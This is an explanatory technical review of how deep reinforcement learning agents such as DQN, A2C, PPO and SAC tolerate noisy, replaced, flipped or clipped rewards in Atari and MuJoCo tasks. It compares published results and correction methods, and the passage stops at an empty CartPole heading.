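# How well deep reinforcement learning agents tolerate noisy rewards in games and simulated control

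## Agents, rewards and the ways a reward can be perturbed

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and it learns to make the total reward as large as possible. In deep reinforcement learning the agent is a neural network. Researchers usually test these agents on video games and simulated robots, because a computer can easily run millions of trials and the reward is exact, since the game keeps the score or the simulator computes how fast a robot is moving.

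Rewards are seldom exact outside a simulator. Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mention noisy sensors and human teachers who respond only at some steps. Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, add that two instructors may give different feedback on the same behaviour. Researchers have therefore deliberately perturbed the exact rewards of games and simulators and measured how much the agents still learn. In these experiments, the true reward is the one the task defines, and the observed reward is the perturbed version the agent receives in training.

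### One game of Pong

In Pong, a table tennis game for the Atari 2600 console, the agent controls the right paddle and the computer controls the left. The Farama Foundation's *Pong* documentation page lists six actions, including moving the paddle and doing nothing. The state is the situation in which the agent must choose an action. A single screen image does not fully capture the state because it does not show which way the ball is moving, so Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave their agent the last four images together.

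The reward is +1 when the ball gets past the opponent, -1 when it gets past the agent, and 0 at every other step. The first side to reach 21 points wins (*Faster Deep Q-learning using Neural Episodic Control*, 2018). One game is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return, which here is between -21 and 21. In training, agents usually maximise a discounted return instead, in which a reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a point won 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37.

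A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value function V(s) is the discounted return the agent can expect from state s onward if it follows its policy, and Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and then follows its policy. In Pong, when the agent hits the ball out of the opponent's reach, the value rises immediately, but the reward stays 0 until the ball leaves the screen and the agent receives +1. Most of the learning in Pong happens at steps like this, where the reward is 0 and the agent must rely on its own estimates.

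### How five agents learn from a reward

DQN (deep Q-network), the agent of Mnih and colleagues, estimates Q for every action. It stores each step it plays in a memory and trains on random samples from that memory. For each sample it computes the target

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

the observed reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, as the network itself estimates it, and then moves Q(s, a) towards y. A target made in this way, part reward and part the agent's own estimate, is a bootstrapped target. An error in r goes straight into y, and later into the targets of the states that led there.

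A2C (advantage actor-critic) learns a policy, the actor, alongside a value function, the critic. It is the synchronous version of a method from *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) that runs on many copies of a task in parallel. In its simplest form, A2C computes r + γV(s′) − V(s) after each step, which measures how much better the step turned out than the critic predicted. The action becomes more probable if the result is positive and less probable if it is negative, so an observed reward that is too high by chance makes an ordinary action more likely.

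PPO (proximal policy optimization) works much like A2C but sums rewards over longer stretches of play and uses the critic mainly as a baseline. It also trains several times on the same batch of play, which could change the policy too much. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) therefore takes the ratio of an action's current probability to its probability at the start of the batch and clips it to a narrow band around 1. This removes the incentive to make the action much more or less probable. This clipping is unrelated to reward clipping.

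DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) and SAC (soft actor-critic) suit tasks where an action is a set of continuous numbers, such as the torques on a robot's joints, so the agent can't list every action and pick the best. DDPG trains a critic to estimate Q from bootstrapped targets and a memory, as in DQN. It also trains a second network to output a single action, adjusting it to raise the critic's estimate. SAC works the same way, except that its policy keeps some randomness. It adds a bonus to the reward for unpredictable actions, and it uses the lower of two critics' estimates to guard against overestimating Q. The bonus makes SAC sensitive to the scale of rewards. If the bonus's weight stays fixed and all rewards shrink by half, randomness counts for twice as much relative to them.

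### Atari games and MuJoCo tasks

The Atari experiments run on the Arcade Learning Environment, a common interface to hundreds of Atari 2600 games (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012). The reward is typically the change in score from one frame to the next, so it is zero most of the time, and its size otherwise depends on the game's scoring.

Four tasks built on the MuJoCo physics simulator recur in this literature. HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional, two-legged runner, Hopper is a single leg that must hop, Walker2d is a pair of legs, and Reacher is an arm with two joints that must bring its fingertip to a target. According to the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, *Hopper*, *Walker2D* and *Reacher* pages, all four give a reward at every step. Hopper and Walker2d end the episode when the robot falls. Hopper counts as fallen when its torso drops below a height of 0.7 or tilts by more than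 0.2 radians. HalfCheetah and Reacher always run for their full length.

The scores below come from Romoff and colleagues. The MuJoCo scores are PPO's average returns at the end of a million training steps. The Pong score is A2C's average over all of training, including the early losses.

| Task | Reward | Steps per episode | Random policy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | +1 or -1 when a point ends, otherwise 0 | varies | -20.7 | 9.95 |
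| HalfCheetah | forward speed, minus a penalty for large actions | 1,000 | -272 | 1,392 |
| Hopper | 1 for staying up, plus speed, minus penalty | up to 1,000 | 17 | 1,855 |
| Walker2d | as Hopper | up to 1,000 | 1.5 | 2,341 |
| Reacher | minus the distance to the target, minus penalty | 50 | -43.1 | -6.5 |

Dividing an episode's total reward by its length gives an average of about 1.4 per step for a trained HalfCheetah agent and about -0.13 for a trained Reacher agent. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is then about 7% of the typical reward in HalfCheetah and about 77% in Reacher. This ratio is the relative noise, and it can differ tenfold between experiments with the same noise level. For Pong, it is not obvious what to divide by, because noise of 0.1 is small relative to a point, but no point is scored on nearly every step, and the reward the agent observes is then all noise.

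### What researchers do to the reward

Most of the experiments use one of five perturbations. Romoff and colleagues used the first three in the table below. Wang and colleagues studied flips, in which one reward value turns into another with some probability. When there are many values, a confusion matrix lists these probabilities. The fifth perturbation is reward clipping, which limits every reward to the range from -1 to 1. Unlike the others, it was meant to help training. Scores differ so much between games that Mnih and colleagues, who introduced clipping, could not easily have used one learning rate for all of them without it.

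| Perturbation | Observed reward when the true reward is r | Average observed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | r plus a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ | r |
| Random replacement | with probability p, a random number between -1 and 1 | (1 − p)r |
| Dropped reward | with probability p, zero | (1 − p)r |
| Flip between +1 and -1 | with probability p, −r | (1 − 2p)r |
| Clipping | r, cut to the range from -1 to 1 | the clipped value itself |

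In the first four rows, the perturbation is drawn at random again at every step, so the errors average out. With σ = 0.4, the mean of 100 observations of the same reward is typically off by 0.04, and the mean of 10,000 by 0.004. An agent that plays from pixels rarely sees exactly the same screen twice, but its network gives similar values to similar screens, so it still does some of this averaging.

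An error that is fixed for each state does not average out over repeated visits. If a faulty sensor always adds 0.4 to the reward in one corner of a room, the ten-thousandth visit is as misleading as the first, and an agent that learns well will learn to go there. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that any agent can be misled without some assumption about how the rewards are corrupted. Wang and colleagues point out that their positive results do not contradict this, because in their model the chance of a flip depends only on the true reward, not on the state.

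### More variance, a smaller signal, or the wrong goal

A perturbation affects the agent's final policy mainly through its effect on the average reward. Zero-mean Gaussian noise adds variance without changing the average, so the best policy stays the same, but the agent needs more data or smaller learning steps to find it.

If each reward r is dropped with probability p, its average becomes (1 − p)r. Romoff and colleagues note that this keeps the ranking of actions intact, because every average is multiplied by the same positive number. Random replacement also keeps the ranking intact in their experiments, but only because the replacement values average zero. Noise is order-preserving if it leaves the ranking of policies by expected return unchanged. Such noise can still be harmful. If 95% of rewards are dropped, the signal shrinks to a twentieth of its size, and randomness in which rewards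 get through adds variance.

Other perturbations reverse the ranking of policies. In CartPole, a small task, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns +1 per step until the pole falls or 200 steps have passed. Wang and colleagues changed some of these rewards to -1. When the probability of this change is 0.7, the average observed reward is -0.4 per step, so an episode of 200 steps brings an average total of -80 and an episode of 10 steps brings -4. The best policy under the observed reward is therefore to drop the pole as soon as possible, and more data will strengthen the agent's preference for that policy.

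Clipping can also reverse the ranking of two outcomes, even without randomness. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) reports that in Ms. Pac-Man a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost at least 100. Clipping reduces both rewards to 1, so two pellets earn more than one ghost, although their true reward is at most half as large.

### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding the same number to every reward favours no state or action over another. This is harmless in HalfCheetah, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps and an extra 0.5 per step raises every policy's return by exactly 500.

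In Hopper, the length of an episode depends on the policy, so adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is better. A policy that stands still and receives 1 per step for all 1,000 steps would have a return of 1,000. One that leaps forward, receives 4 per step and falls after 300 steps would do better, with a return of 1,200. Adding 0.5 to every reward would raise the returns to 1,500 and 1,350, making standing still the better policy because it receives the constant for 700 more steps.

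Discounting greatly weakens this effect. With γ = 0.99, steps beyond the 300th hardly count, and the constant would have to exceed 57 before standing still gave the higher return. Discounting does not help when the constant makes every reward negative. Each further step then lowers the return at any discount, so the agent does better by ending the episode early, as in the CartPole example.

Experimenters can add a constant to the reward without meaning to. Suppose a game's rewards are 0 and 1, and each flips into the other with probability 0.1. A true 0 then averages 0.1 and a true 1 averages 0.9, so the noise on average multiplies every reward by 0.8 and adds 0.1. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, a few Atari games, including Breakout, stay frozen until the player presses a button, with no reward and no end to the episode. An agent that never pressed it would have a true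 return of zero, but its observed return would grow by an average of 0.1 per step for as long as the experimenter let it run.

### How the experiments keep score

In most of the experiments, the researcher trains the agent on the observed reward and then scores it on the true reward. Mnih and colleagues did this as early as 2013, when they clipped rewards only during training and evaluated their agents on the unmodified games. To interpret the score, the researcher needs to compare it with the scores of a clean run, in which the same agent trains for as long on the true reward, and a policy that picks actions at random.

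A raw score is hard to interpret without the scores of a random policy and a clean run. In HalfCheetah, a random policy scores -272 and the clean run 1,392, so a return of 0 is about 16% of the way from the random score to the clean one. In Atari, even the clean run often uses altered rewards, because Wang and colleagues, like many others, clip the rewards of every agent, including those they train on "true" rewards.

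The random policy is also a fairly weak baseline. Bellemare and colleagues compared their early learning agents with other simple baselines, including one that repeats a single action throughout the game. In Asterix, that baseline scored 650, while random play scored 288. In Tennis, doing nothing beat every agent they trained, because a player who never plays loses no points.

Two runs of the same agent can produce very different results by chance alone, so researchers repeat each run with several seeds (numbers that determine the run's random choices) and report the average. Romoff and colleagues used ten seeds for each MuJoCo setting and three for each Atari setting.

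## Random noise added to rewards in MuJoCo and Atari

Zero-mean noise leaves the best policy unchanged, but how much an agent loses in a normal amount of training has to be measured. Romoff and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every reward while training PPO on four MuJoCo tasks for a million steps and A2C on six Atari games for ten million steps. The table gives average true returns over the last 100 episodes in MuJoCo and over all of training in Atari.

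| Task | Random policy | σ = 0 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (PPO) | -272 | 1,392 | 977 | 339 | 122 | -131 |
| Hopper (PPO) | 17 | 1,855 | 1,690 | 1,171 | 1,420 | 844 |
| Walker2d (PPO) | 1.5 | 2,341 | 1,412 | 678 | 393 | 400 |
| Reacher (PPO) | -43.1 | -6.5 | -17.3 | -22.4 | -26.3 | -29.1 |
| Breakout (A2C) | 1.7 | 252 | 223 | 114 | 28 | 6.9 |
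| Pong (A2C) | -20.7 | 9.95 | 0.07 | -14.6 | -20.5 | -20.5 |
| Qbert (A2C) | 164 | 4,540 | 3,344 | 1,584 | 609 | 413 |
| Beam Rider (A2C) | 337 | 2,152 | 1,555 | 417 | 398 | 391 |
| Seaquest (A2C) | 68 | 1,381 | 619 | 786 | 297 | 163 |
| Space Invaders (A2C) | 148 | 630 | 543 | 421 | 301 | 218 |

In HalfCheetah, PPO loses a quarter of its lead over a random policy with noise of σ = 0.1, and more than nine tenths with σ = 0.4. The agent keeps the largest share of its lead in Hopper, 45% at σ = 0.4. At that level it keeps no more than 15% in any Atari game, and in Pong it is already no better than random play at σ = 0.3. The irregularities in the Hopper and Seaquest rows are probably due to chance, since each score averages only a few runs.

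### Replacing rewards at random

In a second set of runs, Romoff and colleagues replaced each reward, with some probability, with a random number between -1 and 1. PPO's return on HalfCheetah was 293 when they replaced 10% of rewards, 55 at 20%, -164 at 30% and -432 at 40%. The score at 40% is well below the random policy's -272, probably because noisy updates push the policy towards large torques, which the task penalises. In Breakout, A2C scored 149 at 10%, 45 at 20% and 13 at 30%. In Pong, its score fell to -13.9 at 10% and to the level of random play at 20%.

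A replacement probability and a standard deviation are different kinds of number, but the mean squared error of the observed reward puts them on one scale. For Gaussian noise this error is σ². For 10% replacement in HalfCheetah, Romoff and colleagues measured 0.034, which is what Gaussian noise of σ = 0.18 would give. The scores agree fairly well with that conversion:

| Task | 10% replaced | σ = 0.2 |
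|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 293 | 339 |
| Walker2d | 720 | 678 |
| Reacher | -21.7 | -22.4 |
| Pong | -13.9 | -14.6 |
| Hopper | 1,580 | 1,171 |

Replacing 40% of the rewards introduces an error equivalent to Gaussian noise with σ = 0.37, but all four MuJoCo scores are lower than under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.4, though only Hopper's is much lower. Replacement also removes 40% of the true reward signal, which Gaussian noise leaves in place.

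### How noise adds up over an episode

A Pong point arrives once in a long while, but noise arrives at every step, so what counts is the noise in the return.

Suppose the reward k steps from now carries an independent error ε_k with standard deviation σ. The discounted return then carries the error ε_0 + γε_1 + γ²ε_2 + …, in which the k-th term has variance γ^(2k)σ². The variances of independent errors add, so the total is

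σ²(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = σ²/(1 − γ²),

and the standard deviation is σ/√(1 − γ²). With γ = 0.99 this is about 7.1σ. Noise of 0.3 per step therefore becomes noise of 2.1 in the return, twice the value of the point that the agent is trying to win. An agent that judged a shot by such returns would need about 18 of them to bring the error of their average down to 0.5, and about 450 to bring it down to 0.1.

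A critic reduces this error because the agent can sum rewards for only a few steps and use the estimate V for the rest. A2C commonly sums five rewards and adds the critic's value for the state reached after them. The sum then contains only five new errors, and for σ = 0.3 their combined standard deviation is 0.66 instead of 2.1.

PPO usually uses generalized advantage estimation, which reduces the weight of later rewards gradually. It computes r + γV(s′) − V(s) at every step and sums these terms with weights that shrink by a factor of γλ per step, where λ is between 0 and 1. For a given critic, the noise in that sum is σ/√(1 − (γλ)²). With λ = 0.95 this is 2.9σ, less than half of 7.1σ.

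But the critic learns V from the same noisy rewards. Averaging over many visits to a state cancels much of the noise, but any error left in V affects every action that leads to that state. In Pong, one paddle movement usually changes the chance of winning the point only slightly, so noise of 0.66 in each five-step sum is still many times larger than the difference the policy has to detect.

### The reward estimator

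Romoff and colleagues proposed removing the noise before it reaches the critic. Their method adds a separate network, the reward estimator R̂, and changes training as follows.

1. The agent plays and stores the states, actions and observed rewards.
2. The estimator trains on these data to minimise the squared error (r − R̂)². The prediction that minimises squared error is the mean, so the estimator moves towards the average observed reward in each situation.
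3. The agent computes its learning targets with R̂ in place of r. The critic's target becomes R̂ + γV(s′).
4. Early in training, when R̂ is still poor, the agent uses a mixture of r and R̂ and shifts it gradually towards R̂ over the first fifth of the updates. Without this step some runs diverged completely.

The argument for the method is exact in a small task, where the agent can keep a table with one entry per situation. The variance of the ordinary target is

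var[r] + var[γV(s′)] + 2 cov[r, γV(s′)],

where the covariance, cov, is positive if high rewards tend to go with high next values. Let R̂ be the mean of N observed rewards from the same situation. The first and last terms then shrink to 1/N of their size, and the variance of the target falls by

(1 − 1/N)(var[r] + 2 cov[r, γV(s′)]).

This is a reduction whenever the covariance is zero, positive, or negative but less than half of var[r] in size. Noise drawn independently at each step increases var[r] without changing the covariance, so the estimator removes more variance as the noise grows. Romoff and colleagues confirmed the effect on a chain of five states that gave rewards of 1, 2 or 5 half of the time. With the estimator, the value function stayed accurate at learning rates too high for ordinary training.

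A neural network does not store a separate estimate for each situation, so its predictions can have consistent errors that do not average out. These errors depend heavily on the network's inputs. In HalfCheetah and Reacher, the reward includes a penalty for large actions, and an estimator that receives only the state cannot distinguish large actions from small ones. With such an estimator and no noise, PPO scored 174 on HalfCheetah instead of 1,392, and -99.9 on Reacher, far below random play. Romoff and colleagues therefore gave the estimator the state, action and next state in MuJoCo, while the state alone was enough in Atari.

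| Task | σ = 0, without estimator | σ = 0, with | σ = 0.4, without | σ = 0.4, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,392 | 1,245 | -131 | 563 |
| Hopper | 1,855 | 1,832 | 844 | 1,580 |
| Walker2d | 2,341 | 2,456 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Reacher | -6.5 | -7.1 | -29.1 | -25.7 |
| Breakout | 252 | 271 | 6.9 | 210 |
| Qbert | 4,540 | 4,639 | 413 | 2,905 |
| Seaquest | 1,381 | 993 | 163 | 321 |
| Pong | 9.95 | 9.88 | -20.5 | -20.3 |

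The gains under noise are large in Breakout, Qbert and Hopper but close to zero in Pong, probably because the agent loses nearly every point in Pong and so gives the estimator very few examples of won points. In HalfCheetah, the estimator recovers about half of the clean run's lead over random play. Romoff and colleagues report this as a 494% gain, but the percentage is large because the baseline is close to random play.

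With clean rewards, the estimator reduces the return by 11% in HalfCheetah and 28% in Seaquest, and by little or nothing in the other tasks in the table.

Romoff and colleagues also trained a version of each agent that predicts the reward as a side task but still learns from the observed reward. Under noise of 0.4, these versions scored -150 on HalfCheetah and 10.9 on Breakout, about the same as the plain agents. The benefit therefore comes from replacing the observed reward with the predicted one, not from what the network learns by predicting it.

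### Predicting the variance of the reward

Suzuki and Ogata (2021), in *Stable deep reinforcement learning method by predicting uncertainty in rewards*, left the observed rewards unchanged but adjusted the weight of each critic error. Their agent is a version of A3C, the asynchronous predecessor of A2C. An extra branch of the network predicts a variance ν for each state, and the loss divides the critic's squared error by 2ν, so the critic learns less from errors in states where the predicted reward noise is high. A penalty on large ν keeps the network from predicting high variance everywhere.

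The experiments used Breakout, Seaquest and Pong with noise variances of 0, 0.03 and 0.05 (σ of 0, 0.17 and 0.22), with five runs for each setting. The new agent converged faster than the same agent without the branch at every noise level, but their best scores were about the same. The difference was largest at σ = 0.17, and at 0.22 the new agent's results also got worse.

The agent probably did not gain by recognising noisy rewards. The noise had the same variance at every step, so the agent had no cleaner steps to favour. The agent also learned faster without added noise. Suzuki and Ogata suggest that ordinary Atari rewards already contain some uncertainty, but the extra branch may instead have made the network easier to train.

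### PPO under larger noise

Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, found that PPO hardly gets worse at σ = 1, although the results above imply that it should fail completely. They trained PPO on the same four MuJoCo tasks for two million steps, with 20 seeds per setting. The 2024 preprint, *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework*, lists the scores at each noise level.

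| Task | Clean | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,621 | 3,097 | 2,660 | 2,453 |
| Hopper | 2,123 | 2,702 | 2,717 | 2,679 |
| Walker2d | 2,222 | 2,117 | 2,097 | 1,933 |
| Reacher | -4.9 | -9.2 | -10.9 | -10.3 |

The standard errors are around 200 to 250 in HalfCheetah and 110 to 170 in Walker2d, so most of the differences in these two rows could be due to chance. Scores in Hopper are higher with noise than without, and only scores in Reacher are clearly worse.

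The contrast is just as sharp when rewards are replaced with random numbers. Chen and colleagues first drew these numbers from the range -1 to 1, as Romoff and colleagues did, and then from the whole range of rewards possible in each task. The table compares the scores when 40% of rewards are replaced.

| Task | Romoff and colleagues, -1 to 1 | Chen and colleagues, -1 to 1 | Chen and colleagues, full range |
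|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | -432 | 2,928 | 1,511 |
| Hopper | 560 | 2,612 | 2,434 |
| Walker2d | 287 | 1,776 | 1,936 |
| Reacher | -38.0 | -9.0 | -44.5 |

### Relative noise

The two studies probably added their noise to rewards of very different sizes. Many PPO programs rescale rewards before the agent learns from them. One common method, described in the comments of a code module on *reward scaling*, divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards. If an experimenter adds noise with σ = 0.4 after this step, the noise applies to the rescaled reward, which can be far smaller than the raw one.

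The errors that Romoff and colleagues measured imply the size of the rewards to which they added noise. When a reward drops to zero with probability p, the mean squared error is p times the mean squared reward. In HalfCheetah, they measured errors of 0.002 to 0.004 for p between 0.6 and 0.95. Dividing each error by its p gives a mean squared reward of about 0.004, so the typical reward was about 0.06, or at most 0.07. Trained agents in their runs earned an average raw reward of about 1.4 per step, about 20 times as much.

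Their figures for replaced rewards also suggest that the noise was added after reward scaling. Replacing 10% of rewards that average 1.4 would give a mean squared error of at least 0.23, but they measured 0.034. A divisor of about twenty is also plausible for reward scaling. An agent that earns 1.4 at every step has a discounted sum near 140, and an untrained one has a sum near or below zero, so the sum varies by tens over the course of training. The order of scaling and noise is still an inference from these numbers, but they would be hard to explain otherwise.

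On this reading, σ = 0.4 was about six times the typical reward in HalfCheetah. The table below gives the same ratio for the other tasks. It also shows how much of its lead over a random policy PPO kept when noise was added, as a share of its lead in the clean run.

| Task | Typical reward | Relative noise at σ = 0.4 | Lead kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.06 | 6.2 | 8% |
| Walker2d | 0.12 | 3.5 | 17% |
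| Hopper | 0.14 | 2.8 | 45% |
| Reacher | 0.17 | 2.3 | 38% |

PPO's performance fell most in the two tasks with the highest relative noise. The pattern is weaker at σ = 0.1, because performance fell more in Walker2d than in HalfCheetah, so relative noise is at best a rough guide to how much performance falls.

Chen and colleagues used the PPO program from Spinning Up, an OpenAI teaching library. By default, that program trains on raw rewards. Their HalfCheetah agent trained without noise earned about 2.6 per step, so even noise with σ = 2 was about 0.8 times the typical reward. The lowest noise that Romoff and colleagues tested, σ = 0.1, was about 1.6 times the typical reward on their scale. Relative to the typical reward in HalfCheetah, the later study's "large" noise was about half the earlier study's "small" noise.

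Chen and colleagues' replacement experiments support this explanation, because they vary only the size of the random numbers and keep the agent and program the same. At 40% replacement, widening the range of the random numbers from [-1, 1] to the full range of rewards cut PPO's return in HalfCheetah from 2,928 to 1,511. The wider range made little difference in Hopper and Walker2d. These two tasks end when the robot falls, so if the random rewards were positive on average, they rewarded the agent for staying up, which may have offset some of the harm.

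Relative noise also helps explain when the reward estimator is useful. When Chen and colleagues added Gaussian noise to HalfCheetah rewards, PPO averaged 2,872 with the estimator and 2,736 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they replaced 40% of rewards with values from the full range, PPO scored 2,219 with the estimator and 1,511 without it. A run took 30 minutes with the estimator and 26 without it.

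In HalfCheetah at σ = 0.4, Romoff and colleagues measured a mean squared error of 0.006 for the estimator and 0.16 for the observed reward. Always predicting zero would have given an error of about 0.004, so the estimator's low error shows that it removes noise but is little evidence that it can distinguish good steps from bad ones.

### Why Reacher does not fit

Reacher has the smallest raw rewards of the four tasks, about -0.1 per step for a trained agent, so the noise Chen and colleagues added at σ = 2 was about twenty times the typical reward. PPO still scored -10.3, much closer to its noise-free score of -4.9 than to the -43.1 that Romoff and colleagues measured for a random policy. This suggests that the size of the noise relative to the reward does not alone determine how well PPO learns. In Romoff and colleagues' own runs, PPO did worse with less noise, scoring -17.3 at σ = 0.1.

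Part of the explanation may be that the reward gets closer to zero as the agent improves. A random policy in Reacher receives about -0.9 per step, much of it as a penalty for large actions. Noise with σ = 1 is then about as large as the reward, and the agent can still learn to avoid large actions. Later it has to move the fingertip slightly closer to the target, which changes the reward by far less than the noise does. A score that improves most of the way and stalls at about -10 fits this account.

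Reward scaling could have made the early stage harder for Romoff and colleagues' agents. Early returns in Reacher are large and varied, so scaling divides the reward by a large number, while noise added afterwards keeps its full size. The studies also differed in ways unrelated to scaling. Chen and colleagues trained for twice as many steps as Romoff and colleagues, and each of their updates averaged the noise over 4,000 steps rather than about 2,000. No experiment has yet separated these causes by running the same PPO program with noise added before scaling in some runs and after it in others.

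Another weakness of the ratio is that it divides by the typical reward, while an agent learns from differences between the rewards of different actions. Adding 10 to every reward in HalfCheetah would make the relative noise much lower at the same σ, but it would not make the task easier to learn.

### Newer agents and noise with a non-zero mean

Better agents earn larger rewards, so a fixed amount of raw noise becomes a weaker test. Kim, Ki and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Based One-step MeanFlow Policy Optimization*, trained several agents on HalfCheetah for five million steps without reward noise. PPO reached 7,113, SAC 11,099 and their new agent, SOM, 15,790. These scores average 7 to 16 per step, so raw noise of σ = 1 would be only 6% to 14% of the reward by the end of training.

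*Reward Inflation* (2026) examines a method that steadily raises the scale of rewards during training. Gaussian noise in the observations, actions and rewards made SAC do worse on four MuJoCo tasks. With rewards inflated by 2%, it did as well as or slightly better than plain SAC. The comparison does not show how much of the drop came from the reward noise.

*Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added noise with a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.2 to the rewards. SAC did worse on HalfCheetah and on Ant, a four-legged walker, but better on Hopper. The paper attributes the worse results to unstable value estimates. However, a spread of 0.2 is tiny compared with the reward of 11 per step that SAC earned on HalfCheetah in Kim and colleagues' runs.

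The mean of the noise is a more likely cause. With γ = 0.99, an extra 1 per step raises every value by as much as 100, and the critic has to learn this offset before its estimates are of much use. In Hopper, the extra 1 doubles the reward for staying up, which may be why the score rose.

The choice of network seems to matter little for noise tolerance, at least in small tasks. In *Sample-Efficiency of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Riehl, El-Baklish and colleagues (2026) trained PPO on five classic control tasks, such as balancing a pole, using an ordinary network and a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, which learns a curve for each connection. The Kolmogorov-Arnold network reached similar scores with about 40% fewer samples. Gaussian reward noise made both networks' results more variable but did not change the general pattern.

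Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, tested PPO with a perturbation that resembles Gaussian noise but is added only when the true reward is zero or negative. The noise had a variance of 0.1 and a mean of up to 3 in Walker2d. It changes the ranking of policies because, with a mean of 3, a step with a true reward of -0.5 gets an observed reward of 2.5 on average, more than a step with a true reward of 2.

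PPO's true return in Walker2d fell from 2,862 without the perturbation to -260 with it. Walker2d gives a reward of 1 for every step the robot stays up, so a negative return means that the robot was moving backwards fast enough to outweigh this reward. PPO had learned to do well on the observed reward, which favored moving backwards.

Liu and colleagues' method relies on a known result. If every state has a number Φ(s), called its potential, then adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward does not change how policies rank. Their agent learns a potential and subtracts this term, so that PPO trains on a simpler reward with the same ranking. Without the perturbation, this raised the return in Walker2d from 2,862 to 3,386. With the perturbation, it raised the return from -260 to -188, still below the 1.5 that Romoff and colleagues measured for a random policy. If noise changes the ranking of policies,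 subtracting the term cannot restore it, because the subtraction preserves the ranking implied by the observed reward. Liu and colleagues also found that changing the variance of the noise made little difference, as one would expect if the mean caused the damage.

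## Flipped rewards and confusion matrices

Unlike zero-mean Gaussian noise, a flip shifts the average reward by an amount that depends on the true reward. Wang and colleagues worked out how to undo this shift and tested the correction on CartPole, Pendulum (a small task in which the agent swings a rod upright) and seven Atari games.

### The confusion matrix

In a game with a high reward r₊ and a low reward r₋, two flip rates describe the noise. e₊ is the probability that the agent observes r₋ when the true reward is r₊, and e₋ is the probability that it observes r₊ when the true reward is r₋. With M reward values, the flip rates form a confusion matrix C. Its entry in row j and column k is the probability of observing the k-th value when the true reward is the j-th, so each row sums to 1.

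Wang and colleagues set the amount of noise with a single number, the noise weight ω:

C = (1 − ω)I + ωN.

I is the identity matrix, which represents no flips, and N determines what values flipped rewards take. The experiments used three versions of N.

| Version | Where a flipped reward goes |
|---|---|
| Symmetric | to the mirror position in the ordered list of values, so the lowest becomes the highest |
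| Rand-one | to one randomly chosen value for each true value |
| Rand-all | to any value, with randomly chosen probabilities |

By this definition, symmetric noise never changes the middle value in a list with an odd number of rewards. The rewards in Pong are -1, 0 and 1, so the noise swaps won and lost points but leaves every 0 unchanged. In the other Atari games, the clipped rewards are 0 and 1, so the noise also turns 0s into 1s. The same ω therefore perturbs the rewards much less in Pong than in Seaquest.

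### The surrogate reward

The correction replaces each observed value with a new number, chosen so that the average comes out right. Let x₊ be the number the agent receives when it observes r₊, and x₋ the number it receives when it observes r₋. A true r₊ appears as r₊ with probability 1 − e₊ and as r₋ with probability e₊, and the same reasoning applies to a true r₋. The averages are right if

(1 − e₊)x₊ + e₊x₋ = r₊

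e₋x₊ + (1 − e₋)x₋ = r₋.

Solving these two equations gives the surrogate rewards:

x₊ = ((1 − e₋)r₊ − e₊r₋) / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

x₋ = ((1 − e₊)r₋ − e₋r₊) / (1 − e₊ − e₋).

Suppose the rewards are 1 and -1 and each flips 20% of the time. Then x₊ = (0.8 + 0.2)/0.6 = 1.67 and x₋ = -1.67. When the true reward is 1, the agent receives 1.67 in 80% of cases and -1.67 in the other 20%, which averages to 1.

For more than two reward values, the same conditions become CR̂ = R, where C is the confusion matrix, R lists the true values and R̂ lists the surrogate ones. If C has an inverse, then R̂ = C⁻¹R. Suppose a game pays 0, 1 or 2, and a faulty sensor reports 60% of the 2s as 0. The average observed reward for a true 2 is then 0.8, so an agent would prefer to collect 1s. The surrogate values are 0, 1 and 5. The sensor still reports 40% of the 2s correctly, and replacing each of those with 5 brings the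 average back to 2.

Wang and colleagues proved that a simple form of Q-learning still finds a near-optimal policy with surrogate rewards, and that the number of samples it needs grows by at most a factor of the order of 1/det(C)². For two reward values, det(C) is 1 − e₊ − e₋. The factor is about 2.8 with 20% flips in both directions, 6.25 with 30% and 25 with 40%. With 50% flips, C has no inverse because the observed reward no longer depends on the true one. The proof covers only small tasks with a finite number of states, so these factors do not predict how much longer a deep agent has to train.

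With only two reward values, the correction is less powerful than it looks. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision*, write the average observed reward as

(1 − e₊ − e₋)r + e₋r₊ + e₊r₋,

which is the true reward times a factor, plus a constant. The surrogate reward removes the constant and divides by the factor. For rewards of 1 and -1 with equal flip rates the constant is zero, so the correction merely multiplies every observed reward by the same number. It multiplies the noise too, and the agent finds it no easier to tell a good action from a bad one. The correction therefore matters most where the constant does harm, or where the flip rates add up to more than 1 and the factor is negative.

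### The threshold in CartPole

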